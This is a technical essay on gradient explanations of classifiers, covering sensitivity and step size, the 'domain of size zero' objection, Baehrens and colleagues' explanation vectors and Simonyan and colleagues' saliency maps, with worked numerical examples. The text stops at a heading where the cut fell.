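# Gradients as local explanations of classifiers: what the infinitesimal limit gives, and why it can be unstable

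## Sensitivity, the gradient and the objection to it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "dog" or "car" for a photograph. Engineers start from a formula with many adjustable numbers and tune those numbers on examples whose classes they already know. The tuned formula is often too long for anyone to follow, so the people who build classifiers, and the people whose loans or diagnoses depend on them, ask why a particular input got its label. One answer is a gradient explanation, which consists of the rates at which the classifier's output would change if each part of the input changed by a vanishingly small amount. David Baehrens and colleagues proposed it for class probabilities in 2010, and Karen Simonyan and colleagues made pictures from it for image classifiers in 2013.

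The classifier's input is a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Each number is a feature, such as the count of a word in an email or the brightness of a pixel. For each class, the classifier computes a logit, a real number that is larger when the input is stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. An explanation accounts for either the logit or the probability of a class, and the chosen number is called the score, f(x). A local explanation accounts for the score at one input only.

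### Sensitivity depends on the size of the change

An obvious way to find out whether a feature matters is to change it and watch the score. If a feature moves from x to x + h, the sensitivity of the score to that feature is

[f(x + h) − f(x)] / h,

the change in the score divided by the change that caused it. Mathematicians call this the difference quotient. It contains a free choice, the step h, and the answer depends on that choice.

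The simplest classifier that shows this has one feature, x, and two classes whose logits differ by x. Softmax then reduces to the logistic function, f(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, passing 0.5 at x = 0. At x = 4 the probability is 0.982, which is close to certainty. The sensitivity at that input is as follows.

| Size of the change | Sensitivity when x falls | Sensitivity when x rises |
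|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1205 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 0.0294 | 0.0113 |
| 0.1 | 0.0185 | 0.0168 |
| tending to 0 | 0.0177 | 0.0177 |

The largest entry is 27 times the smallest, and both are correct. Lowering the input by 4 (h = −4) moves it through the steep part of the curve to the point where the classifier assigns both classes equal probability. Raising it by 4 moves it further onto the flat part, where the probability can hardly increase, an effect called saturation. The entries also depend on the choice of score. If the score were the difference between the logits, which is x itself, every entry in the table would be 1.

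Only the last row does not depend on the step size h. As h shrinks, the quotients from both sides converge to the derivative f′(x). For the logistic function, this equals f(x)(1 − f(x)), which at x = 4 is 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.0177. With many features, each has a partial derivative, found by varying that feature while holding the others fixed, and the gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of these partial derivatives.

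The gradient comes with a model of the score attached. For a change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) in the input, the first-order Taylor model is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ,

where the dot means: multiply each feature's gradient entry by that feature's change and add up the results. For a differentiable score, the error of this model shrinks faster than δ does, so that the error divided by the size of δ tends to zero. That is a statement about a limit, and it gives no bound on the error at any particular size. In the logistic example, a fall of 0.1 leads the Taylor model to 0.98025 when the true score is 0.98016, which is very good. After a fall of 4 the model gives 0.911 and the truth is 0.5.

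Statisticians face the same problem with the derivative of a prediction, which they call a marginal effect and commonly read as the change in the prediction when a feature rises by one unit. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) followed the tangent of a curved prediction function from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5. The tangent's error was almost as large as the actual change in the prediction. They pointed out that interpreting a derivative requires a step size, even though computing it does not. They recommend reporting the difference f(x + h) − f(x) instead, with a step h that suits the question, such as one kilogram of body weight (h = 1,000 if the data are in grams). The difference is exact for that step, but it hides the shape of the function between the two ends, and a large step may land where the model had no training examples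 and behaves erratically.

Scholbeck and colleagues also considered decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes/no questions and give the same prediction to all inputs with the same answers. The prediction is constant except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, regardless of how a larger change in the features would affect the prediction.

### What "a domain of size 0" means

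The best-known objection to gradient explanations is that they are linear models fitted to a domain of size zero. The phrase comes from *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), which does not spell it out mathematically, though it can be made exact.

Take a single feature and an interval from x − h to x + h. Among all straight lines a + bt, look for the one that comes closest to f(x + t) as t runs from −h to h, where "closest" means that the squared gaps, added up over the interval, are as small as possible. This is an ordinary least-squares fit, and calculus gives its slope:

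b = ∫ t f(x + t) dt / ∫ t² dt = (3 / 2h³) ∫ t f(x + t) dt,

with both integrals running from −h to h. Now replace f(x + t) by its Taylor series, f(x) + f′(x)t + f″(x)t²/2 + f‴(x)t³/6 and so on. The constant term and the t² term drop out, because after multiplication by t their contributions on the left of x cancel those on the right. The t term contributes exactly f′(x), and the t³ term leaves f‴(x)h²/10. So the slope of the fitted line is the derivative plus an error that shrinks with the square of the interval's width. For the logistic function at x = 4 the fitted slope is 0.0457 when h = 4, 0.0193 when h = 1, and 0.0177 when h = 0.1.

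In *Differentiation by integration using orthogonal polynomials, a survey*, Diekema and Koornwinder (2011) traced the formula to a 1938 paper by Cioranescu and found that several later authors had rediscovered it, apparently without knowing of one another. Lanczos was the one who reached it through least squares, in 1956. The survey proves the limit under weak conditions and covers a case that matters for many neural networks, whose scores are made of flat pieces joined at creases. The derivative does not exist at a crease, but the fitted slope still converges to the average of the slopes on the two sides.

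With many features, the same calculation over a small cube around the input gives one coefficient per feature, and each coefficient tends to the matching entry of the gradient as the cube shrinks. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, include the gradient in a general scheme of this sort. They define a local explanation as the simple model that best matches the classifier over a chosen neighbourhood, and the plain gradient is the case where the neighbourhood shrinks to nothing.

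The phrase is therefore accurate if it is read as a limit. If the domain were a single point, the slope formula would give zero divided by zero, and the slope would be undetermined because any number of lines pass through one point. The gradient also depends on the score at nearby inputs, but not on the score at inputs any fixed distance away.

Narrowing the window of a fit can make its slope unstable, because the fit no longer averages over the small irregularities of the function. He and Kang (2026) studied this problem in *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)*, where they wanted to recover equations from noisy physical measurements. The error of a slope estimate has a part due to the function's bending, which falls as the window narrows, and a part due to noise, which grows. For a least-squares slope at a fixed spacing between measurements, the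 variance caused by noise grows as 1/h³, where h is the window size, so halving the window multiplies this variance by eight.

A classifier ordinarily gives the same input the same score every time, but fine ripples in the learned function can disrupt its gradient as much as noise would. Adding 0.0001·sin(1000x) to the logistic score changes no score by more than 0.0001, but it adds 0.1·cos(1000x) to the derivative. This term swings between −0.1 and 0.1, while the original derivative was only 0.0177. An input 0.003 away can therefore have a gradient of the opposite sign, even though the least-squares slope over an interval with h = 1 changes by less than a millionth. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) contains a general result of this type. The gradient fully describes how a linear function varies, but it gives no useful information about a linear function with noise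 added, because the gradient at a point can be changed without changing the predictions on a given sample. Whether trained classifiers have ripples of this kind is a separate, empirical question.

### Explanations as approximate models

The remark about size zero is a small part of a broader argument about explainable AI. Mittelstadt and colleagues complained that most of the field built simplified copies of complicated classifiers and called the copies explanations. Some of these copies give each feature a single weight, as a gradient does, and others consist of nested yes/no questions. In their view, such copies are more like the approximate models scientists use than like what philosophers or psychologists mean by an explanation.

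Mittelstadt and colleagues gave Newtonian physics as an example of a useful approximation. Schools teach it and engineers rely on it, but it fails at very large and very small scales, and satellite navigation would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Physicists can use it safely because they know where it fails. The paper borrows from the philosopher Mary Hesse a way of sorting a model's properties into those known to match the real thing, those known not to match it, and those for which nobody knows yet. People who receive an approximation need this sorting to know over what range of inputs it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Without this, Mittelstadt and colleagues argued, a local approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading. They observed that researchers mostly avoided testing their approximations and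 marking out the range.

They accepted that an expert who knows the range over which a local approximation is accurate can use it to answer "what if" questions without outside help, much as an engineer uses Newton's laws. But they worried about giving the same approximation to someone refused a loan. For such people they preferred contrastive explanations, which describe an alternative input that would have led to a different outcome.

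On their account, linear approximations face a three-way trade-off between the simplicity of the model, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy there. The trade-off is hard because of curvature, meaning that the sensitivity to a feature varies with how far the feature moves, as the logistic table shows, and because features depend on one another. They illustrated both problems by adapting an example from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), in which a hypothetical program classifies arthropods from a short table. In the table a bee has six legs and four wings, a fly six legs and two wings, and a spider eight legs and no wings.

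Suppose someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they learn that it has only three wings, they will hardly change their mind, since it is probably a bee that lost a wing. If they learn that it has two, they may well decide it is a fly. Say their belief in "bee" is 0.95 at four wings, 0.93 at three and 0.15 at two. The sensitivity per wing is then 0.02 for a loss of one wing and 0.40 for a loss of two. Wings come in whole numbers, so there is no true limit here, but the closest equivalent to the gradient is the sensitivity to losing one wing. Someone who looked only at that value would think that wings barely matter.

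The same person will call the creature a spider only if it has eight legs *and* no wings. Mittelstadt and colleagues asked whether this belief depends wholly on legs, wholly on wings, or weakly on both, and left the question open. It has no single answer, as a simple score for "spider" shows. Let u be 1 if the creature has eight legs and 0 if it has six, let v be 1 if it has no wings and 0 if it has some, and let the score be u × v. For a creature with six legs and no wings, the gradient is (1, 0), so the score depends only on legs. For one with eight legs and wings, it is (0, 1), so the score depends only on wings. A least-squares fit over all four combinations gives each feature a weight of one half. For the spider itself, with eight legs and no wings, the gradient is (1, 1), so the Taylor model predicts that the score falls by 2 when both features change, although it can only fall by 1.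 Each answer is right for its own domain, which supports their conclusion that the choice of domain governs how well a linear model performs.

Researchers had responded to these problems in two ways. Some switched features on and off instead of varying them by degrees, as in the widely used method LIME, but it is unclear what "off" should mean for a salary or a pixel. Others let the size of the change go to zero, where sensitivity has a single value, the gradient. Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote of this second approach that the model "may exhibit large amounts of instability while offering limited predictive power".

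The passage on the gradient is only a few sentences long, and its claim is qualified with "may". It contains no experiment, no example of an unstable gradient and no measurement of how badly one predicts. It cites the work of Baehrens and colleagues and of Simonyan and colleagues as prominent examples, but tests neither. The general argument gives the objection some support. If a recipient must know the range over which an approximation holds, the gradient is awkward because it comes with no range, whereas a model fitted over a stated interval comes with that interval. But someone could measure the gradient's range afterwards, and then the comparison with Newtonian physics would favour the gradient. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made a similar complaint at the time, judging gradient-based sensitivity suboptimal for explaining modern models because of discontinuous explanations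 and "gradient shattering", in which the gradients at neighbouring inputs are barely related.

### Instability and weak prediction are separate charges

The sentence about the gradient contains two separate criticisms. An explanation is unstable if a small change to the input, or retraining the classifier, changes it a lot. It has weak predictive power if it is a poor guide to the score after a change of some stated size. Shrinking the domain can cause both problems. A tiny domain doesn't average out local fluctuations in the score, so the explanation can be unstable. It also covers almost no distance, so the explanation can be a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

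The gradient of the logistic function at x = 4 is stable, but it poorly predicts the effect of a large change in the input. Moving the input to 4.01 changes the gradient by one per cent, from 0.01766 to 0.01749, and the gradient is continuous everywhere. But when the input falls by 4, the function drops by 0.48, while the gradient at x = 4 predicts a drop of 0.07.

Gradient explanations can differ between training runs even when each gradient predicts its own model exactly. Suppose a classifier's input includes the same temperature twice, from two sensors that always agree. One training run might end with the score f = x₁ and another with f = x₂. The two models give identical scores on every input they will receive, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one explanation gives all the credit to the first sensor and the other gives it all to the second. Each gradient still predicts its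 own model perfectly, for changes of any size and in any direction, because both models are linear. A least-squares fit over a cube of any width would return the same two sets of weights, so the instability doesn't depend on the size of the domain.

Instability between neighbouring inputs of one fixed model is harder to separate from bad prediction. Suppose the Taylor models at two inputs both stay within ε of the true score throughout some shared ball of radius r. Then the two linear functions differ by at most 2ε in that ball, so their gradients differ by at most 2ε/r. For instance, if both models are accurate to 0.01 over a radius of 0.5, their gradients differ by at most 0.04. So when two neighbouring inputs have very different gradients, at least one of the Taylor models must predict badly for some change of moderate size. But a stable gradient can also predict badly. The logistic gradient,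 for example, would pass any reasonable test of stability, yet it misses 85 per cent of the drop.

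## Computing the gradient of a class probability

Researchers were differentiating neural networks with respect to their inputs well before anyone offered the derivatives as an explanation of a single prediction. A neural network is a predictor built from layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass the sum through a fixed curve. Engelbrecht (1999), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Multilayer Neural Networks*, reported that researchers had used derivatives to delete inputs and units that hardly affected the output, locate the boundaries between classes, and check whether small hardware errors would upset a network. Some applications were closer to explanation. One group looked for the psychiatric measurements that most affected the predicted outcome of a disorder, and another looked for the variables behind lost electricity production at a nuclear power plant. Some of these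 researchers computed exact derivatives, and others approximated them with difference quotients for a small fixed step.

Most of this work described a network as a whole. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) reviews and implements the partial derivatives method, in which the analyst computes the derivative at every example in a data set and then summarises the results for each input by their mean or root mean square. If the derivative of the score with respect to an input is 1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half, the mean is 0 and the root mean square is 1, and neither shows that raising the input raises the score for some examples and lowers it for others.

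An early "saliency map" for neural networks was global too. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, trained networks on 64 brain scans, eight from each of eight people, to recognise whether a person was resting or doing a finger exercise. They defined the saliency of a point in the scan as the rise in the network's training error when that point was removed. Scans have too many points to retrain the network after each removal, so they estimated the rise from a Taylor expansion. This gave one map for the whole network, which peaked in the part of the brain that controls movement. The map did not explain why the network classified any particular scan as it did.

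Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained the decision at an input by the gradient at that input, without averaging. They motivated this with a toy problem in which points inside a right-angled triangle belong to one class and points outside it to the other. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole data set, and a global method will correctly weight them equally. But along each of the two shorter sides the class depends almost entirely on one coordinate, while along the longest side and at the corners it depends on both.

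### The explanation vector

Baehrens and colleagues began with an ideal case. Suppose inputs X and labels Y come from some joint probability distribution. The Bayes classifier g* gives each input its most probable class, and no classifier makes fewer errors on average. The explanation vector of an input x₀ is

ζ(x₀) = ∇P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x), evaluated at x = x₀.

This is the gradient of the probability that the assigned label is wrong, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the assigned class less likely. The published formula uses g*(x) instead of g*(x₀). In the preprint of the same title, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) fixed the class at x₀, which is easier to work with. The two versions differ only on a boundary between classes, where the error probability may not be differentiable.

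Nobody knows the true distribution in practice. For a trained classifier with two classes, Baehrens and colleagues therefore took the learned probability of the positive class, p(x), and defined the explanation as

η(x₀) = ∇p(x₀).

A positive entry in η means that raising the feature makes the *positive* class more likely, whichever class the classifier chose. For an input in the negative class, η plays the same role as ζ; for one in the positive class, the signs are reversed. If η is (0.3, −0.1), raising the first feature by 0.1 increases the probability by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.1 decreases it by about 0.01. The vector η points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest, so moving along −η pushes a positive case towards the negative class.

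The sizes of the gradient's entries are comparable only if the features have comparable scales. The entry for body weight is a thousand times smaller when weight is measured in grams rather than kilograms, and this change of units also changes the direction of fastest rise. Pizarroso and colleagues warn that derivatives can mislead for this reason unless the analyst normalises the inputs first. Baehrens and colleagues normalised theirs in their experiments on flowers and molecules, so each entry there is a rate of change per standard deviation of the feature.

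### A formula for Gaussian processes

Their main example was Gaussian process classification, which outputs a probability and did well on drug-discovery data. It compares a new input x with every training example xᵢ by means of a kernel, a function that is large when two inputs are similar. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²). The evidence for the positive class is a weighted sum of these similarities,

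f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

with weights αᵢ that come from training. The method also supplies a variance v(x), which measures the uncertainty about f(x) and grows with distance from the training examples. The probability is

p(x) = Φ(z), with z = f(x)/√(1 + v(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. (The values of f and v are themselves approximations, since the exact ones have no formula.) The chain rule then gives

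∇p = φ(z) · [ ∇f/√(1 + v) − f ∇v / (2(1 + v)^{3/2}) ],

where φ is the normal bell curve. For the RBF kernel, the entries of ∇f are

∂f/∂xⱼ = −2w Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−w‖x − xᵢ‖²)(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ),

so each training example contributes a pull towards itself or a push away, and distant examples contribute almost nothing. The variance has a similar derivative, so the computer can evaluate the whole gradient without choosing a step size.

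The first term in the brackets is the feature's effect on the evidence, and the second is its effect on the uncertainty. Take an input with f = 2 and v = 0.5625, so that z = 1.6 and the probability is 0.945. If a feature raises the evidence at a rate of 1 and doesn't change the variance, its gradient entry is 0.089. If it also raises the variance at a rate of 0.5, the entry drops to 0.060. If it raised the variance at a rate above about 1.56, the entry would be negative, and increasing the feature would lower the probability of the positive class even while raising the evidence for it. The factor φ(z) multiplies both terms and falls from 0.40 at z = 0 to 0.0044 at z = 3, so the gradient at 99.9 per cent confidence is about one-ninetieth as long as at 50 per cent, other things being equal.

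Because of this uncertainty, the model's probability returns to 0.5 far from all training examples. If an input lies in a negative region near the edge of the data, moving away from the data raises the probability towards 0.5, so the gradient points away from every positive example. Baehrens and colleagues saw this in a corner of the triangle plot when they drew all the arrows at the same length. At their true lengths the arrows were too short to see, and they concluded that the effect is harmless when one is looking for the features with the largest gradient entries. That is reasonable for someone comparing gradients at many inputs, but a person who receives only one gradient, for an unusual input, has nothing to compare its length with.

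### Classifiers that give only labels

Many classifiers do not output a probability. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, computes a weighted sum of kernel values plus a constant b, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b, and assigns the class according to the sign of f. With an RBF kernel, differentiating f directly can give a slope with the wrong sign far from the data, where every term of the sum approaches zero.

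A small example makes this concrete. Put a positive cluster at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, and let

f(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²).

At x = 3, on the far side of the positive cluster, f is 0.018 and its slope is −0.073. According to the slope, lowering x makes the input "more positive", even though this moves it toward the negative cluster. If the same two bumps are treated as the densities of two equally common classes, the probability of the positive class is the positive bump's share of the total, 1/(1 + e⁻⁴ˣ), which rises with x everywhere. The raw output falls because both bumps are fading, even though the positive one's share is still growing. Baehrens and colleagues mention Platt's 1999 method, which turns an SVM's output into a probability by passing it through an S-shaped curve. That would not fix this problem, because an increasing function of f has a gradient in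 the same direction as f's.

They built a second classifier instead, one that imitates the first and has a usable probability:

1. Let the original classifier g label a set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The labels cost nothing, so the set can be as large as one likes.
2. Place a Gaussian bump of width σ on each of these inputs. The estimated probability of a class at x is the share of the total height at x that comes from inputs with that label. Statisticians call this a Parzen window estimate.
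3. Choose the σ at which the imitation disagrees with g on the fewest test inputs.
4. At the input z that needs explaining, take the gradient of the imitation's probability for all classes other than g(z).

The formula for the last step looks forbidding in the paper, but it simplifies. Let q be the imitation's probability that the label g(z) is wrong. Let m_same be the average of the inputs with the same label as z, each weighted by the height of its bump at z, and let m_other be the same average for inputs with other labels. Then

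ζ̂(z) = q(1 − q)(m_other − m_same)/σ².

The explanation is a vector that points from the typical nearby member of the input's own class toward the typical nearby member of the other classes. It gets shorter when the model imitating the classifier gives one class a probability close to 1.

This is the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, with a neighbourhood of size σ, rather than of the classifier itself, so the objection that gradients describe a domain of size zero applies to it less directly. The copy is built only from the classifier's labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label receive exactly the same explanation, which Baehrens and colleagues accept. If two temperature sensors always agree, the copy would give them equal credit, whichever one the classifier had learned to use. Using the copy removes one source of instability but hides a real difference between the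 models. Direct gradients preserve that difference, so Pizarroso and colleagues go too far when they write that the derivatives of any sufficiently accurate network will be the same regardless of how it was trained.

### Flowers, digits and molecules

The first experiment used Fisher's data on 150 iris flowers, with petal and sepal length and width as the four features. The task was to distinguish *Iris versicolor* from *setosa* and *virginica*. Baehrens and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which classifies each flower by the labels of the four most similar training flowers. It doesn't provide a probability gradient, so they needed the imitation. The classifier got 4 of 50 test flowers wrong, and the best-fitting imitation had σ = 0.26 and an error of 3 per cent.

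The explanations depended mostly on the petals, and they had opposite signs for *setosa* and *virginica* because *setosa* petals are smaller than *versicolor* petals and *virginica* petals are larger. Averaging the explanations over the data set would have cancelled much of the petals' effect.

For the second experiment they trained an SVM to separate handwritten twos from eights, using 100 images of 16 × 16 pixels from the US Postal Service (USPS) collection. The SVM classified every training image correctly and misclassified 5 per cent of another 100. The imitation's labels differed from the SVM's on only 2 per cent of the test images, but labels mainly show where the boundary lies. The slope of the probability on either side of the boundary comes from the imitation and its chosen width.

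Baehrens and colleagues also started from images of digits and took equal steps in the direction of each image's explanation vector, without recomputing the vector along the way. Several twos turned into eights as the missing strokes appeared. One "two" was really a dash that had got into the data by mistake, and its explanation showed sensibly which parts to add and which to remove. Some eights never became twos, which Baehrens and colleagues attributed to their lying deep inside the cluster of eights. The explanations were also less distinct on the test images than on the training images. The paper gives no success rate, and the experiment is only suggestive about how well a gradient predicts the effect of larger changes. It does show that following a fixed gradient direction sometimes, but not always, leads across the decision boundary.

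The third and most ambitious experiment predicted the results of the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a chemical causes mutations, a property drug developers want to avoid. Baehrens and colleagues had results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds and tested it on the other 4,512. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.84, which means that a randomly chosen mutagenic compound received a higher score than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one 84 per cent of the time. Since this classifier outputs probabilities, they could use its own gradient and did not have to build a second model to imitate it.

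Chemists already knew of some substructures that make compounds mutagenic, called toxicophores, and of others that cancel the effect of certain toxicophores. The model was not given this knowledge. Across all 4,512 test compounds, the gradient entries for nine of ten known toxicophores were mostly positive, and those for all five detoxifying substructures were mostly negative. The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, occurs in very few of the compounds and in too few training examples for the model to learn its effect.

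Ranking all 142 features by mean gradient tested whether a chemist could have discovered the toxicophores this way. The nine toxicophores had a mean rank of 19, and aromatic nitrosamine came 81st. The five detoxifying substructures had a mean rank of 138, compared with 140 if they had taken the last five places. The results held on ten further random splits of the data.

The findings so far are global, and the older practice of averaging derivatives could also have produced them. The evidence for local explanations comes from the steroids, a family of compounds with a backbone of four fused carbon rings. An epoxide, a small ring containing an oxygen atom, usually makes a molecule mutagenic. Almost all the non-steroids with epoxides had positive gradients for that feature, whereas almost all the steroids with epoxides had gradients just below zero. Steroids are immune to the mutagenic effect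 of epoxides, as Glatt and colleagues had reported in 1983. To check whether any small group would look equally unusual, Baehrens and colleagues compared a random set of compounds with the rest. A statistical test for a difference between two distributions gave a p-value of 0.12 for the random set and 0.00, to two decimals, for the steroids. Baehrens and colleagues also found a similar but weaker effect for aliphatic nitrosamine, and knew of no earlier discussion of it in the pharmaceutical literature.

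This is good evidence that the gradients reflected real chemistry, but only as a distribution over many compounds. A histogram over thousands of compounds can peak on the correct side of zero while many of the individual gradients are wrong, and Baehrens and colleagues noted that single outliers do not affect the histograms. The histograms therefore can't tell a chemist whether the gradient for one particular compound is right. The features are also whole-number counts, so a chemist can add one epoxide but not the tiny fraction of one that a gradient describes. Baehrens and colleagues concluded from the slopes that adding toxicophores would raise the predicted probability, but they did not report adding one and running the model again.

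Checking explanations against known toxic groups is still a useful test in this field. *Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* (Walter et al., 2024), for example, used mutagenicity alerts from the expert system Derek Nexus as the correct answers.

### Zero vectors, window widths and outliers

Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that the method can fail. For example, three clusters might lie in a row from left to right, with the middle one belonging to one class and the outer two to the other, so that only the horizontal coordinate matters. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at a maximum, so the gradient is zero and the explanation gives no weight to any coordinate, even though a large enough step to the left or right would change the class.

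Their remedy is to use the next term of the Taylor series. When the gradient is zero, a small step δ changes the probability of the other class by about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Among steps of a given length, this change is greatest along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. For example, if the probability of the other class near the centre is 0.05 + 0.2x₁², then H has the entry 0.4 for x₁ and zeros elsewhere, and the eigenvector is (1, 0), which correctly identifies the horizontal coordinate. The eigenvector has no sign, because moving either way has the same effect. The remedy fails if the probability is completely flat around the input, as it is for a classifier that gives only hard labels, because the Hessian is then zero too.

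For such classifiers they recommended a wider Parzen window, and they showed how the width affects the explanations of an SVM trained on points in a unit square. With σ = 0.00069, the width that agreed best with the SVM's labels, the explanations were non-zero only along the class boundaries. With σ = 0.1, the arrows inside each region pointed towards the other class, as they should. With σ = 1.0, the arrows took only two directions, and some were plainly wrong. The simplified formula accounts for both extremes. When the window is very narrow, q is practically zero away from the boundary. A very wide window turns the two weighted averages into the plain averages of the two classes, so every arrow lies along the same line and its direction depends only on the label.

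The paper reports a preference for 0.1, which is understandable on practical grounds, but step 3 of its own procedure had selected 0.00069. The imitation most faithful to the labels gave the least useful explanations, so someone had to choose the scale by hand, a choice the limit h → 0 was supposed to make unnecessary.

An outlier, such as a single mislabelled training example, can also leave a local bump in the learned probability. Baehrens and colleagues observed that outliers affect the nearby gradient more than the prediction. The reason is the same as for the fine ripples added to the logistic score, since a Gaussian bump of height 0.1 and width 0.05 changes the probability by at most 0.1 but can change the gradient by 1.2. They also found bumps without outliers when they deliberately chose a poor kernel setting for a Gaussian process. Its output varied by only about 0.001 over the whole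 square, and the explanations followed the small bumps in it, though the overall trend towards the positive class was still visible.

To reduce the effect of outliers, Baehrens and colleagues proposed replacing the gradient at an input with the mean of the gradients in a hypercube around it, but they reported no experiment with this method. SmoothGrad later did something similar, averaging gradients over inputs with random noise added. In one dimension, the average of the derivative from x − h to x + h is exactly [f(x + h) − f(x − h)]/(2h), which is the sensitivity to a change of finite size. The method therefore depends on a step size again, and the user must set it to suit the outlier.

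Their main defence was that the gradient explains the model, which "may or may not capture the true situation". If an outlier has distorted the model, the explanation ought to show the distortion. This is a fair answer to the complaint that an explanation gets the chemistry wrong. It holds strictly only where the classifier supplies its own probability, because an explanation computed from a Parzen approximation describes the approximation rather than the classifier. It also doesn't answer the complaint that a gradient predicts the model's own behaviour badly.

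Klaus-Robert Müller, who worked with Baehrens on the earlier paper, later helped to draw a narrower conclusion about what gradients explain. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) considers the common practice of scoring each feature by the square of its gradient entry. These scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the classifier's output, so they explain a variation in the output rather than its value. For a network that detects cars, they show what would make an image more or less a car, but not the more basic matter of what makes it a car at all. Baehrens and colleagues had moved from the first kind of explanation to the second in their digit experiment. The gradient showed which strokes would make a two more like an eight, and they concluded that the classifier had called it a two because those strokes were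 missing.

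## Computing a saliency map for a neural network

The gradient of the Gaussian process in the mutagenicity experiment has a one-line formula. The gradient of an image classifier with millions of weights does not, but a computer can calculate it at a given image about as quickly as it can classify the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this gradient into a picture. They used a convolutional network, which is a neural network that slides small learned filters across the image. They trained it on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top-ranked class was wrong for 39.7 per cent of the validation images.

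### From the class score to a picture

Simonyan and colleagues started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score of a class is a linear function of the image, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. The score of a deep network is far from linear, so they replaced it with its Taylor model around the given image, in which the gradient plays the part of w. A large entry marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. The procedure has five steps:

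1. Run the network on the image and choose a class, normally the one with the highest logit. That logit is the score.
2. Compute the derivative of the score with respect to every number in the image by backpropagation.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. A colour pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue. Keep the largest of its three absolute values as the pixel's brightness in the map.
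5. Do the same for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, and average the ten maps.

The last step copies how the network classified an image, combining its predictions for the same ten versions. Averaging over ten shifted inputs also smooths the published maps a little, so they are not quite gradients at a single input.

Dropping the sign in step 3 removes the direction of each pixel's effect, so a pixel that is bright in the map may either raise or lower the score when it gets lighter in the image. The signs are needed to predict the change in score with the Taylor model. If two pixels have derivatives 2 and −2, brightening both by 0.1 leaves the predicted score unchanged, whereas if both derivatives are 2, the predicted score rises by 0.4. Both cases give the map (2, 2), which is only enough to calculate the largest predicted change when each pixel changes by up to 0.1, namely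 0.4 in either direction.

Step 4 keeps only the largest of the three absolute values, which hides which colour matters and also affects how pixels rank. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, adds the three values instead. A pixel with derivatives (0.5, 0, 0) ranks above one with (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) when we take the largest value, but below it when we add them. Using absolute values has a practical advantage, because signed maps score worse in benchmarks. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods consistently depended on absolute values.

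### Backpropagation by hand

Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, worked from the output back to the input. A network with two inputs is small enough to do on paper. Let it have two hidden units, each of which forms a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

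h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4)

S = 3h₁ − 2h₂

In the forward pass at the input (3, 2), the two sums are 4 and 1. Both are positive, so h₁ = 4, h₂ = 1, and S = 12 − 2 = 10.

The backward pass starts at the output with the number 1 and multiplies it by the weight of each connection it crosses, so the hidden units receive 3 and −2. A ReLU whose sum was positive has slope 1 and lets the number through unchanged. One whose sum was negative has slope 0 and blocks it. Here both numbers get through, and each input adds up what reaches it:

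∂S/∂x₁ = 3 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 4

∂S/∂x₂ = 3 × (−1) + (−2) × 1 = −5

The gradient is (4, −5) and the saliency map is (4, 5). As a check, raising x₁ from 3 to 3.1 raises the score from 10 to 10.4.

A large network works the same way with more layers. One backward pass computes every derivative. Estimating them with difference quotients would take a separate run of the network for each number in the image, or about 150,000 runs for a 224 × 224 colour image.

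### The difference from DeconvNet

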